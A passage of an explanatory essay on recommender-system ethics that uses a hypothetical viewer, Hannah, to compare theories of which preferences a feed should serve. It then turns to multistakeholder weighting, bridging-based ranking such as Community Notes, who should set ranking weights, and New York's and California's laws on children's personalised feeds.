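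A developer could also keep the user as the judge but ask for the rating later, once the advice has had time to take effect. This would catch the false booking, because the user would give a very different rating after arriving at the airport without a ticket. It would help less with the quarrel, because a user who followed advice not to apologise may never find out how an apology would have gone.

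## Which of a person's preferences should count

Hannah, a hypothetical user of a video app, says that one hour a night would be right for her. She has set a one-hour limit, but most nights she overrides it and watches for two hours. Although the company has records of all this, more of them wouldn't settle what the app should do when her hour runs out. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about which of a person's wants others should act on when those wants conflict, and their answers lead to different feeds.

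### Taking choices at face value

The simplest answer is to go by what Hannah does. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the usual argument for this. People say they want a town centre with independent bookshops, then order their books online until the shops close. Stafford thinks the argument is only partly right. One customer's order won't save a shop, so someone can sincerely want it to survive and still sensibly buy elsewhere.

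A second reason for deferring to people doesn't require their choices to reveal anything. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that we may defer to someone's own view of her interests even if we think she could be wrong, perhaps because we value her autonomy or doubt that we know better.

Hannah has made three choices: to watch, to set a limit and to override it. If the company follows her behaviour and keeps showing her videos, it acts only on the third. This requires a rule that the latest choice takes priority, and nothing she has done establishes that rule. Engagement ranking follows it in practice because the system collects a lot of data on what she watches and very little on her limit.

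Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research as a whole lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences in order to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is also a moral justification, since it assumes that satisfying preferences makes people's lives go better. In their view, the research relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

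Hannah's second hour shows where such an account is needed. The company has to infer from her watching the videos that she preferred them, and from her preference that she was better off. The first inference fails if she watched out of habit, and the second fails if she preferred the videos but they harmed her. In either case, a system could still predict her viewing perfectly. The standard tests would not expose the failure because, as Uğurel and Yabe note, they treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) makes the related criticism that recommender research assumes stable preferences when real ones are noisy and depend on context.

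A company could reply that it sells entertainment, as a cinema does, and does not claim to improve anyone's life. That would answer the objection, but the company could then no longer argue that giving users what they want makes its ranking good for them.

Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani examined that phrase in a 2022 article. According to the summary in *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, they hold that watching someone's choices can't tell us what she wants or what is best for her. Khosrowi and Beck's argument goes further. Even if a company could read her preferences directly instead of inferring them from her choices, somebody would have to explain why satisfying those preferences, rather than others she might have had, makes her life better.

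### Correcting for mistakes

The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. In a 1977 essay, he explained that he meant her true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. These can differ from the preferences she acts on. Late at night, with the next video already playing, Hannah is probably not in a fit state of mind to choose, so a company that followed Harsanyi would give her limit more weight than her taps.

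Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought a similar idea into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden set out their argument and then criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them and may as well choose the display that is best for them. Thaler and Sunstein say such policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided otherwise with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

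A feed resembles Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria counter. Their approach would probably lead the company to switch off autoplay after Hannah's first hour but still let her start the next episode with one tap.

Some mistakes are easy to identify. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, so customers often miss the cheapest one. If Hannah pays $4 to rent a film that her subscription already includes, that is also a mistake, and recognising it doesn't require a theory of true preferences. The second hour of comedy is harder to judge because there is no measure like price for comparing it with an hour of sleep.

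Infante and colleagues describe an experiment on coffee mugs that has the same difficulty. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told you already own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Hannah's two answers about her evenings could differ in the same way.

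### Relying on choices that don't conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to use people's choices without first deciding which of two conflicting choices is the mistake. They separate the options from the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a list. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If her choice changes with the conditions, the rule leaves the two options unranked. Before applying this rule, the analyst discards choices made when the person couldn't pay attention, process the information or carry out her intentions.

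Suppose Hannah can watch for zero, one, two or three hours. In the morning she picks one hour, and in the evening she picks two. The company then redesigns the feed, and she starts watching for three.

| Choices the analyst counts | Hours she chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening, before the redesign | 1 and 2 | Both are better than 0 or 3, but neither is better than the other |
| The same, plus evenings after the redesign | 1, 2 and 3 | All three are better than 0, and none is better than another |
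| Morning only | 1 | One hour is better than 0, 2 or 3 |

The first row gives the company some useful guidance. The company shouldn't push Hannah towards a third hour or try to drive her away, and it should admit that it doesn't know whether one hour or two is better for her. The second row exposes a weakness. The company made the feed harder to leave, and the resulting choices remove the objection to a third hour unless the analyst discards them.

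So a lot depends on which choices the analyst discards. Hannah's evening choices look suspect because they depart from her plan, but the morning may distort her judgement too. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if asked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if asked after lunch. The choice after lunch isn't necessarily more reliable, because people who have just eaten may underestimate how hungry they will be. After breakfast, Hannah may likewise underestimate how much she will need to switch off after work.

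Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves gaps, which is more honest than filling them with an analyst's guess. But the app has to do something when the first hour ends, so somebody still has to choose between one hour and two.

### Whether a rational self is waiting to be found

Infante and colleagues reject preference purification, their term for reconstructing what people would choose without their errors. They say it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychological research does not support the existence of such an agent. Careful choices need a psychological explanation as much as careless ones do, and careful thought may not produce preferences that cover every case.

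Their main example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in the cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But unless there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, this knowledge may not be enough for him to decide which to take. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front and breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it, so his choice can depend on the display without being a mistake.

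If Hannah had the same powers, she would always do what she had decided, but she would still have to decide. She might know exactly how much sleep she loses to the second hour and how much fun it is, and still be as unsure as before about what to choose.

Hannah's choices may not contradict each other as she sees them. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that whether choices are inconsistent depends on how an observer describes the options. In the morning, Hannah decides how to spend her evenings in general, and at ten at night she decides whether to watch one more episode. She could want each extra episode when it comes and still not want 365 extra hours a year.

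Reflection doesn't always reveal a preference that was there before. In one hypothetical choice, the statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million and an 89 per cent chance of $500,000. In another, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Many people answer this way, but the two answers together break the axioms of Savage's own theory of rational choice. After rewriting the gambles as draws of numbered lottery tickets, he reversed his second answer and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that another line of thought might have led him to reverse the first. Similarly, Hannah may settle on one hour if she starts by thinking about sleep, or two if she starts by thinking about how little fun there is in her week.

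This is a problem for anyone who wants a recommender to serve reflective preferences, but it doesn't make all correction arbitrary. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work the paper criticises, replied that we can often say what someone would prefer without believing in an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it, and regrets every sugar binge as soon as it's over. He thinks it is uncontroversial that she wouldn't binge if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman's argument would apply to Hannah if she regretted her second hour every time. If she is usually glad of it, she could just as well make her views consistent by deciding that a one-hour limit was too strict.

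Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel in a different way. She agrees that people don't have a hidden set of consistent preferences. But following later work by Bernheim, she suggests that people have more basic aims and form preferences from them when they need to choose. They can then be mistaken, by their own standards, about what serves those aims. If Hannah watches the second hour to relax and it leaves her tense, she has made this kind of mistake, and the company could find out by asking how she feels afterwards. If it relaxes her but she loses sleep, and she wants both relaxation and sleep, her aims conflict and there may be no mistake to correct.

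Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of correction, in which an economist simplifies inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming to have found the person's real preferences. They discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. A company that runs a recommender also has to act on inconsistent data, but unlike the doctor, it can ask Hannah what she prefers.

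### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would rather respect people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them. As Thoma explains, Sugden's opportunity criterion counts a person as better off whenever she gains options and loses none. People who know that their choices vary with context may still want to be free to make them. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a planner who arranges things on their behalf.

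Under this criterion, the company would keep both the limit and the override, and add anything else Hannah might want to use, such as a feed that ends. It wouldn't have to decide whether her morning or evening preferences are her real ones.

The criterion is much less useful for ranking. It compares two situations only if one contains every option in the other and more. If Hannah can find every video by searching, two feeds that show the same videos in different orders give her the same options. The criterion therefore can't rank the feeds, though the order of the videos strongly affects what she watches.

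Locks are another difficulty. People in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to give up money to keep a tool that limited their use. If the company offers Hannah a lock she can't override, she gains an option in the morning, but setting the lock takes one away in the evening. Sugden's supporters could say that she is free to decline the lock. That is a good reason to offer it, but it doesn't settle whether the company should open the lock when she begs at ten o'clock.

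Anwar and colleagues showed with their model that adding a tempting option can leave someone worse off. Sugden need not accept this as an objection, because their model gives each item a fixed value to the user, separate from what she chooses, and he doubts that such values exist.

More options also help only if people can use them well. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) studies whether consumers benefit from choosing between several algorithms. The experiment first establishes what people prefer, then gives them tasks with personalised recommendations from an algorithm. People chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm optimised only for their own utility. So offering several algorithms could be worthwhile if people can tell which one serves them.

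### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) applies this distinction to recommender systems. If Hannah wants to watch another episode but wishes she didn't want to, the first desire is first-order and the second is second-order. On Frankfurt's account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, so an addict who tries to quit and fails is estranged from himself, even though he does what he most wants at that moment.

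Ashton and Franklin use the same distinction to define a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but wishes they didn't. Hannah's second hour fits this definition if she enjoys it. If she has stopped enjoying it, it isn't a guilty pleasure, and the case for helping her stop is much stronger.

Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. A completed episode is at best a sign that Hannah wanted to watch it, and doesn't show whether she was happy to want it. On this view, the company should support her limit. Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves, provided they come with an explanation. If Hannah learned from the app that she was seeing pottery videos because she always watches them to the end, she might realise that she would like to take a class.

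However, second-order desires can come from other people. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint. Similarly, if Hannah's parents taught her that watching television is lazy, her limit could reflect their view rather than hers. Brown's account deals with this in principle by making self-understanding a separate part of being true to oneself, but the company can't tell from the limit alone whose view it reflects. It could ask Hannah why she set the limit, and "I'm exhausted at work" would be a better reason to enforce it than "I feel I ought to".

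### Whether slow judgement should rule

Several of these positions favour the Hannah who sets the limit, as do models like Kleinberg and colleagues', in which only the deliberate self's preferences count as real. Infante and colleagues question whether system 2, the slow kind of thinking, is fit for this role. They argue that fast, automatic thinking evolved first and should be able to produce fairly sensible actions unaided, while slow thinking may exist mainly to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty. They see no reason to assume that slow thinking could produce a full set of preferences on its own. This is a good objection to treating system 2 as a complete rational agent, but the order in which the two kinds of thinking evolved doesn't show which one leads to better decisions about bedtime.

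A more direct reason for caution is that rest and pleasure are goods too. Infante and colleagues mention a two-year-old whose parent limits her chocolate. The limit may be right, but the child isn't mistaken to want more, because chocolate is pleasant. If Hannah spends her days looking after other people, the second hour may be the only part of the day she has to herself. She could easily undervalue it when planning her day in the morning, because an evening of comedy produces no visible result.

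Asking about screen time may also bias people's answers. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A survey that asks Hannah how long she wants to spend on the app draws her attention to the time and away from what she did with it.

The case for her limit is that she sets it with more of her life in mind. At ten o'clock she is thinking about the next episode, while in the morning she can consider both the previous night's fun and the next day's work. The phone experiment gives this some support, because people who had said they wanted to cut down gained more than others from doing so. A deliberate judgement therefore deserves extra weight when it covers things the impulse leaves out, but not if it omits something important, such as the need to relax.

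The company could check by asking Hannah on some mornings whether the previous night's second hour was worth it. She might say it usually is on Fridays but rarely on Tuesdays. A limit that applied only on weeknights would then suit her better than her original rule or her habit.

### Accounts of welfare without preferences

All these positions start from something Hannah chooses, wants or would want, but other accounts of welfare don't. A hedonist would ask how much enjoyment the second hour brings and how much it takes away the next day. Someone who thinks that things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them would ask whether the second hour leaves Hannah with more or less of them. Either could conclude that she should watch less even if she were content with two hours, or that she should ignore her limit and enjoy herself.

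Hausman also denies that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, but he still thinks preferences are useful evidence of it. People usually care about their own welfare and know a fair amount about it, so what they prefer is often good for them. Their preferences are weaker evidence when they have false beliefs, choose against their own interests or are affected by a distortion such as inattention or addiction. On this view, the company would treat both Hannah's viewing and her limit as evidence about her welfare rather than as instructions it must follow.

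Martha Nussbaum objects to relying on preferences because people adapt them to what they can get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a poor, dry region of India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. Before the programme, their reported satisfaction would have been a poor guide to how well they were living. Nussbaum proposes judging people's situation by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Her list includes health, friendship, play and taking part in political life.

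Hannah is not deprived in that way, but other users might be. A man who has no friends nearby and can't afford to go out may watch for five hours a night and say in every survey that he is happy with his feed. His choices wouldn't conflict with his plans, so the company would have no such conflict to alert it. Under Nussbaum's approach, the company would consider what else he could do with his evenings, and the app might help a little by showing him a free club in his area.

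A theory like this needs somebody to write the list, and users may reasonably question why a video company should do it. Nussbaum leaves room for choice by asking governments to secure capabilities rather than make people use them, so someone with plenty of food remains free to fast. But she was writing about what citizens can demand from their governments, and a company does not have a government's duties or mandate.

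Some writers propose a middle way, in which the system follows people's values rather than their preferences. Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life. Edelman, of the School for Social Design, argues that people know best but that their revealed preferences aren't a definitive guide to their values, and he proposes collecting richer information about those values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption, in AI generally, that preferences adequately represent human values. Hannah might say that she values rest, good company and being patient with her children in the morning. These values explain her limit better than the number of hours does, and they suggest other ways to help, such as funnier programmes that end earlier. But they don't show the firm how to trade rest against good company, and the wording of the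 question could affect her answer as much as it could any other.

### Defaults and paternalism

Every feed puts something first and does something when a video ends, so every setting influences Hannah's choices. If the app stops after an hour, critics may accuse the company of paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choices for her own good. Letting autoplay continue also steers Hannah, and the company is less likely to be doing it for her good.

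Companies' rankings already include judgements that go against what users would click on. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which a post that is certain to be shared gains 10 points and one that is certain to be clickbait loses 10. A company that uses a formula like this has already decided that some things people respond to aren't worth showing them, so it can't consistently argue that any further judgement of that kind would be an intrusion.

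The cafeteria argument shows that some default is unavoidable, but it assumes a director who wants to benefit her customers. If she earned a commission on every slice of cake, she would still have to put something at the front of the counter, but that would not justify putting cake there. A company that sells advertising is closer to the director with the commission. *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems*, a thesis that simulated several ways of ordering recommended films, found that ordering them for profit gave consumers 8 per cent less surplus than ordering them for the consumers' benefit. Such results are hard to generalise, according to the thesis, but this one illustrates the conflict of interest.

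A company can't justify its default just by saying that users accept it. Uğurel and Yabe cite research showing that what recommenders optimise differs substantially from what users think they optimise. If Hannah thinks the app selects videos she will be glad to have seen, her continued use isn't consent to a feed that maximises viewing time. Her satisfaction with the settings is also weak evidence of consent, because Stray and colleagues report that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied.

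A company could better justify a default by first telling users what it is meant to achieve. It could then show that people who understood this still wanted the default, and that the company would have chosen the same one if extra viewing earned it nothing. It should also make the default easy to change. The same requirements apply to a default that shortens sessions, because a company can be wrong about what is good for people even when it doesn't profit from the mistake.

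How the company influences people also matters. Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from taking advantage of flaws in people's decision-making. A message after an hour that says "You planned to stop now" gives Hannah a reason, which she can reject, while secretly making the videos duller until she gives up doesn't give her one. Infante and colleagues think this distinction also relies on an inner rational agent. But Hannah doesn't need perfect rationality to benefit from knowing what the app is doing, since she can't object to an influence she doesn't know about.

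More intrusive protection needs evidence of more serious harm. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for such people, but the person has said they want to see them. A platform that stepped in would be acting on a medical guess the user never asked it to make, which itself threatens privacy. Not recommending dieting videos seems justified if the evidence of harm is good. Hiding them from search results needs a much stronger case, because it prevents the person from finding something they have deliberately looked for.

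Hannah's second hour is a milder problem, and she has already said what she wants done about it. If the app stops after an hour because she set that limit, it is following her instruction, so it is hard to call the stop paternalistic. Until she says otherwise, stopping there and leaving the next episode one tap away is easier to defend than playing it automatically. If she still overrides the limit most evenings, the company should ask her whether she wants a stricter limit or a longer one, rather than infer the answer from her taps.

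## Whose preferences should count besides the user's

Even if a company knew exactly how long Hannah would be glad to watch, the way it ranked videos for her would still affect people who never use her account. A comedian earns less if the app stops showing his clips, and her neighbours are at more risk of measles if videos it recommends persuade enough parents not to vaccinate their children. A ranking objective that counts only the user's preferences gives no weight to theirs.

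### People with a stake in the ranking

*Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) sorts those affected into users, item providers, the company that runs the system, and society. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds people affected indirectly, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a singer's recording is played. The conflicts below are partly adapted from these papers.

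| Who is affected | What the user prefers | What they want or need |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians | Songs she already knows | Listeners who will try a new one |
| Small sellers | The best-known brand of kettle | A chance to be noticed |
| Advertisers | A film without interruptions | Her attention halfway through |
| The company | A match on a dating app, so that she can cancel | Another month's subscription |
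| Non-users | The prettiest walk, which passes their houses | Fewer strangers at the gate |
| Fellow citizens | Videos that cast doubt on vaccines | Enough vaccinated people to prevent outbreaks |
| Children | As their teacher, books that are easy to teach | Stories they enjoy |

The neighbours have a stronger claim than the advertiser, because their interest in avoiding measles is a reason to change the ranking even if nobody profits. The advertiser's interest matters mainly because adverts pay for the service.

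A user may want one thing for herself and another for everybody. Milano and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants a single-use plastic product, although many such purchases together harm everyone, including her. She may be like the students who used TikTok but would have paid to be rid of it.

### A weighted sum or a minimum guarantee

Researchers call a recommender that takes several parties' interests into account a multistakeholder system. One way to build it is to add up the parties' utilities, giving each a weight. Suppose a music service has to choose between song A, by a famous band, and song B, by a newcomer. These invented figures show what one play is worth:

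| | Listener | Artist |
|---|---|---|
| Song A | 8 | 1 |
| Song B | 6 | 5 |

If the artist's weight is *w*, then:

score = (1 − *w*) × listener's utility + *w* × artist's utility

With *w* at 0.2, song A scores 6.6 and song B scores 5.8. Raising *w* to 0.4 puts song B ahead, 5.6 to 5.2. The order changes when *w* is one-third, although the songs and the listener are the same.

The figures also put listeners' and artists' utility on a common scale, which nobody has. If the company doubled the artists' figures to 2 and 10, song B would overtake song A at a weight of one-fifth. Choosing how to measure a party's utility can therefore change the result as much as choosing its weight.

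The company could instead maximise the listener's utility while guaranteeing newcomers at least one play in ten. If she hears nine songs like A for every song like B, her average utility is 7.8 rather than 8. Unlike a weighted sum, the guarantee protects the newcomers' share even when listeners would gain a lot from dropping it, though someone still has to justify setting that share at a tenth.

A guarantee can also protect users, but its level depends on the designer's goal. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated system that recommends the most profitable items among those with a predicted rating above some threshold. At a threshold of 4.9, the system has few items to choose from, and at 3.0, users reject many of its suggestions. Profit is highest at 4.5. A threshold that looks like a protection for users can therefore be the one that earns the company most, and users might well prefer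 4.9.

Companies seldom publish such trade-offs. Burke and colleagues found an exception at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company says that commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may influence its recommendations.

### What the method takes from welfare economics

Milano and colleagues trace multistakeholder recommendation to neoclassical welfare economics, which equates welfare with satisfying revealed preferences. The doubts about whether Hannah's second hour is good for her therefore apply to every party whose preferences the system adds up.

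A single account may not represent a single person. If a father who likes westerns shares an account with a daughter who likes cartoons, satisfying the account's "preferences" may satisfy neither of them. It is also impossible to list everyone a recommendation affects. For example, promoting one song may make a genre fashionable, which affects musicians the company has never heard of.

Milano and colleagues reply that systems built only around the user have most of the same problems, and hide some of them. For example, online shops often raise less popular stock in their rankings, which looks like an unexplained bias if the ranking is supposed to serve only the shopper. A multistakeholder objective would make the shop's interest explicit.

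This is a good argument for writing the weights down, but it doesn't show that designers should settle every conflict by addition. The paper adopts a consequentialist approach, which judges actions by their results, because designers find it easier to build into software, but explicitly does not endorse it. Adding up utilities could justify publishing one user's private messages if enough other people enjoyed reading them. Milano and colleagues distinguish effects on utility from effects on rights, and rights such as privacy are better treated as limits on what the system may do than as another term in the sum.

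### When creators respond to the ranking

A company that cares only about its users still has to consider creators, because creators can leave. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz illustrate this in *Recommender Ecosystems* with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. If the system sends everyone to their favourite, the second creator leaves, and the three users who preferred that creator have only the first.

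Suppose each user gets a value of 10 from their favourite creator, and the second creator's fans get only 4 from the first creator. One of the first creator's five users is nearly indifferent between the two and gets 9 from the second.

| Policy | Utility per round, once creators have responded |
|---|---|
| Send each user to their favourite | 5 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 62 |
| Send the nearly indifferent user to the second creator | 7 × 10 + 9 = 79 |

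Under the second policy, one user loses 1 point, the first creator loses a viewer, and each of the three fans avoids losing 6 points. Boutilier and colleagues note that whether this policy is best depends on the social choice function, the rule for combining everyone's utilities into one objective.

A real company wouldn't know which creators were about to leave. If it asked them how large an audience they needed, they would have a reason to exaggerate, though not by so much that the company gave up on them. But the company knows some things that creators don't. When a video fails, its maker can't tell whether nobody wants the subject, the video is poor or too many others have made similar videos. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that platforms share such information without revealing users' data, for example by estimating the audience for a new kind of video.

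Payment rules also affect what creators make. According to Milano and colleagues, Spotify pools subscriptions and divides the money among artists by their share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each. One plays a pop band 90 times and the other plays a folk singer 10 times. Ignoring Spotify's cut, the folk singer gets $2 of the $20, although her only listener paid $10. This gives heavy listeners more influence over which music earns money.

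### Bridging and public service

Some proposals would have rankings serve society as a whole. The best developed is bridging, which *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn) defines as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Designers usually approximate this by ranking a post higher when people who normally disagree with each other approve of it.

X uses bridging to choose which Community Notes to display. These are notes written by users to add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful they are. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, bridging replaced majority rule there in March 2022. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains the method. Leaving out adjustments for how generous each rater is, the system fits this model to past ratings:

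predicted rating = note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It learns the viewpoints from voting patterns, without labelling anyone liberal or conservative. Suppose four raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has −1:

| | General appeal | Slant | Rating from each of the four | Rating from the one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.52 |
| Note B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

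Note A has the higher average because its supporters outnumber its opponents. The bridging score is the general appeal alone, so note B wins.

Public broadcasters such as the BBC have long worked towards different social goals. Their duty of universality includes reaching everyone, covering the full range of genres, serving minorities as well as majorities, and giving the public some shared experiences. They also aim for diversity, which is easy to measure badly. Suppose a music service has ten equal groups of listeners and plays each group only its own genre. Every genre gets a tenth of all plays, so the service looks perfectly diverse, but nobody hears a second genre and no two groups hear the same song. A ranking designed for public service would sometimes give all ten groups the same unfamiliar song, even if each group would have preferred a different song from its own genre.

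### Arguments over social goals

The clearest reason to count other people's preferences is that recommendations to a user can harm them. A man may enjoy false claims about vaccines, but that doesn't entitle him to have a company recommend more of them if the result is an outbreak among his neighbours' children.

Shared knowledge is another reason to count preferences besides the user's. One person who skips the news to watch football hardly affects an election, but if everyone does so, voters know too little to hold a government to account. Recommenders that follow each person's preferences may therefore leave the public less informed than those same people would want. Such goals are hard to achieve, however. Stray and colleagues found only a small, provisional fall in polarisation from their alternative rankings, and no gain in knowledge of the news.

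Critics worry about political bias, but bridging can also be biased against controversial topics without favouring a party. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial topics. People who disagree about abortion may agree about puppies, so a system that rewards agreement will tend to rank links about puppies higher. *Community Notes* (2025) describes a similar criticism of X's notes, that they may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false.

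Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account. A system could compare posts about abortion only with each other, and decide separately how much of the feed they should occupy. That would help keep posts about puppies from crowding out posts about abortion, but the system could still reward harmful kinds of agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appealed to it would score well.

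Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objects to the aim of reducing polarization. He fears that a system rewarded for agreement would soften or silence dissent, and asks whether climate campaigners should have to play down alarming news. He argues that a society sometimes needs extreme views to progress. He also points out that people who deliberate together reach opinions they can endorse on reflection, whereas an algorithm gives users no such chance to think.

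Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging should make conflict more constructive, not remove it, and that existing rankings, designed for far less benevolent aims, already influence public debate. They are right that no ranking is neutral, but this doesn't give a company the authority to choose the alternative. They also cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties while increasing support for political violence. An engineer who picks one of these two measures to judge the intervention by is making a political judgement for everybody.

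Pursuing social goals can also disrespect users' choices. Hannah opened the app for comedy, not to become a better citizen. The Twitter audit found that many people want political posts from their own side, and they may resent a system that treats this as a fault. One reply is that nobody owes Hannah a recommendation, and she can still search for whatever she likes. This justifies declining to promote posts that endanger others, but it is a weaker defence of filling her feed with posts meant to improve her.

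### Who should set the weights

Boutilier and colleagues note that no rule for combining preferences rests on principles everyone must accept, so it matters a great deal who decides these trade-offs.

| Who decides | What they know | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company | How each ranking changes behaviour and revenue | Its owners, and users who are able to leave |
| The user | Her own tastes and plans, but little about effects on others | Herself |
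| A regulator | Complaints, research and whatever data the law lets it demand | Elected politicians and the courts |
| A representative panel | What a cross-section of the public thinks after hearing evidence | Whoever convened it, and the public if it publishes its reasons |

The company running the recommender system knows the most, but it also has its own interests at stake. Boutilier and colleagues warn that conflicts may arise if a platform sets the rule for dividing benefits and also takes a share. Its staff may also lack the freedom to do much better. Burke and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said they had little room to consult the people affected, even when they thought it would be valuable.

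Users are the best judges of how much comedy they want, and they could reasonably choose how much weight to give new artists in their own music queues. They shouldn't have the final say on harm to others, because a user who enjoys vaccine scare stories would give no weight to the harm those stories do to his neighbours.

Regulators are better suited to setting minimum guarantees, such as privacy or protection from discrimination, which they can write down and companies can challenge in court. Letting regulators set the weight on particular kinds of political posts would be dangerous, since a government could use that power to promote its allies.

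A panel chosen by lot avoids some of that danger because its members don't need to win the next election. Ireland has used such panels to discuss abortion law, and France has used one to discuss climate policy. Burke and colleagues describe a technique that would suit a panel, in which people compare pairs of results and software infers the weights from their answers, so nobody has to state a weight directly. In the example of the two songs, a member who prefers to recommend song B gives the artist a weight of more than one-third.

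But the panel would depend on the company's forecasts, and its members would leave before anyone knew whether those forecasts were right. It would need independent experts and a date to meet again. It is probably best to divide the decisions. Law would set the minimum guarantees, panels would advise on social goals, users would control what mainly affects them, and companies would publish the weights and their measured effects.

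### Feeds for children

Children's choices, including their agreement to a company's terms, carry less authority than adults' because children have less experience of the consequences and are still learning to control their impulses. A parent can decide for them, but a parent's preferences don't always match the child's, and a rule that suits a seven-year-old may be too strict for a seventeen-year-old.

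New York has made parental consent the main safeguard. Its SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, takes effect on 25 January 2027. According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), the Act stops covered platforms from showing under-18s a personalised feed, or sending them notifications at night, without verified consent from a parent. The final rules, issued on 28 July 2026, cover platforms whose users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on such feeds, with exemptions for smaller services. The child must agree before the company contacts the parent.

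A child without parental consent can still use the platform and see posts from accounts they follow, according to Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), which gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation. The state can't take legal action until after 24 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*.

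The law defines these "addictive" feeds by how they select posts, not by their effect, so it covers a personalised feed of maths lessons but not a chronological feed that a child can't stop scrolling. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act* defends the law by saying that children who spend more time on social media are more likely to suffer from depression, anxiety and poor sleep. That association doesn't show how much of the harm comes from personalisation. Unhappiness may lead children to spend more time online, and adults who switched to X's chronological feed reported no measurable change in wellbeing.

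Some of the burden falls on adults, who have to prove their age to keep a personalised feed. Platforms can estimate it from a selfie, infer it from other verified information or check an identity document, but must offer an alternative to government ID. They must also delete the data once they have used it, with limited exceptions.

California's SB 976, passed in September 2024, also requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a child an addictive feed. From January 2027, companies must take steps to establish users' ages instead of acting only when they know a user is a minor. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of the law in place but blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes.

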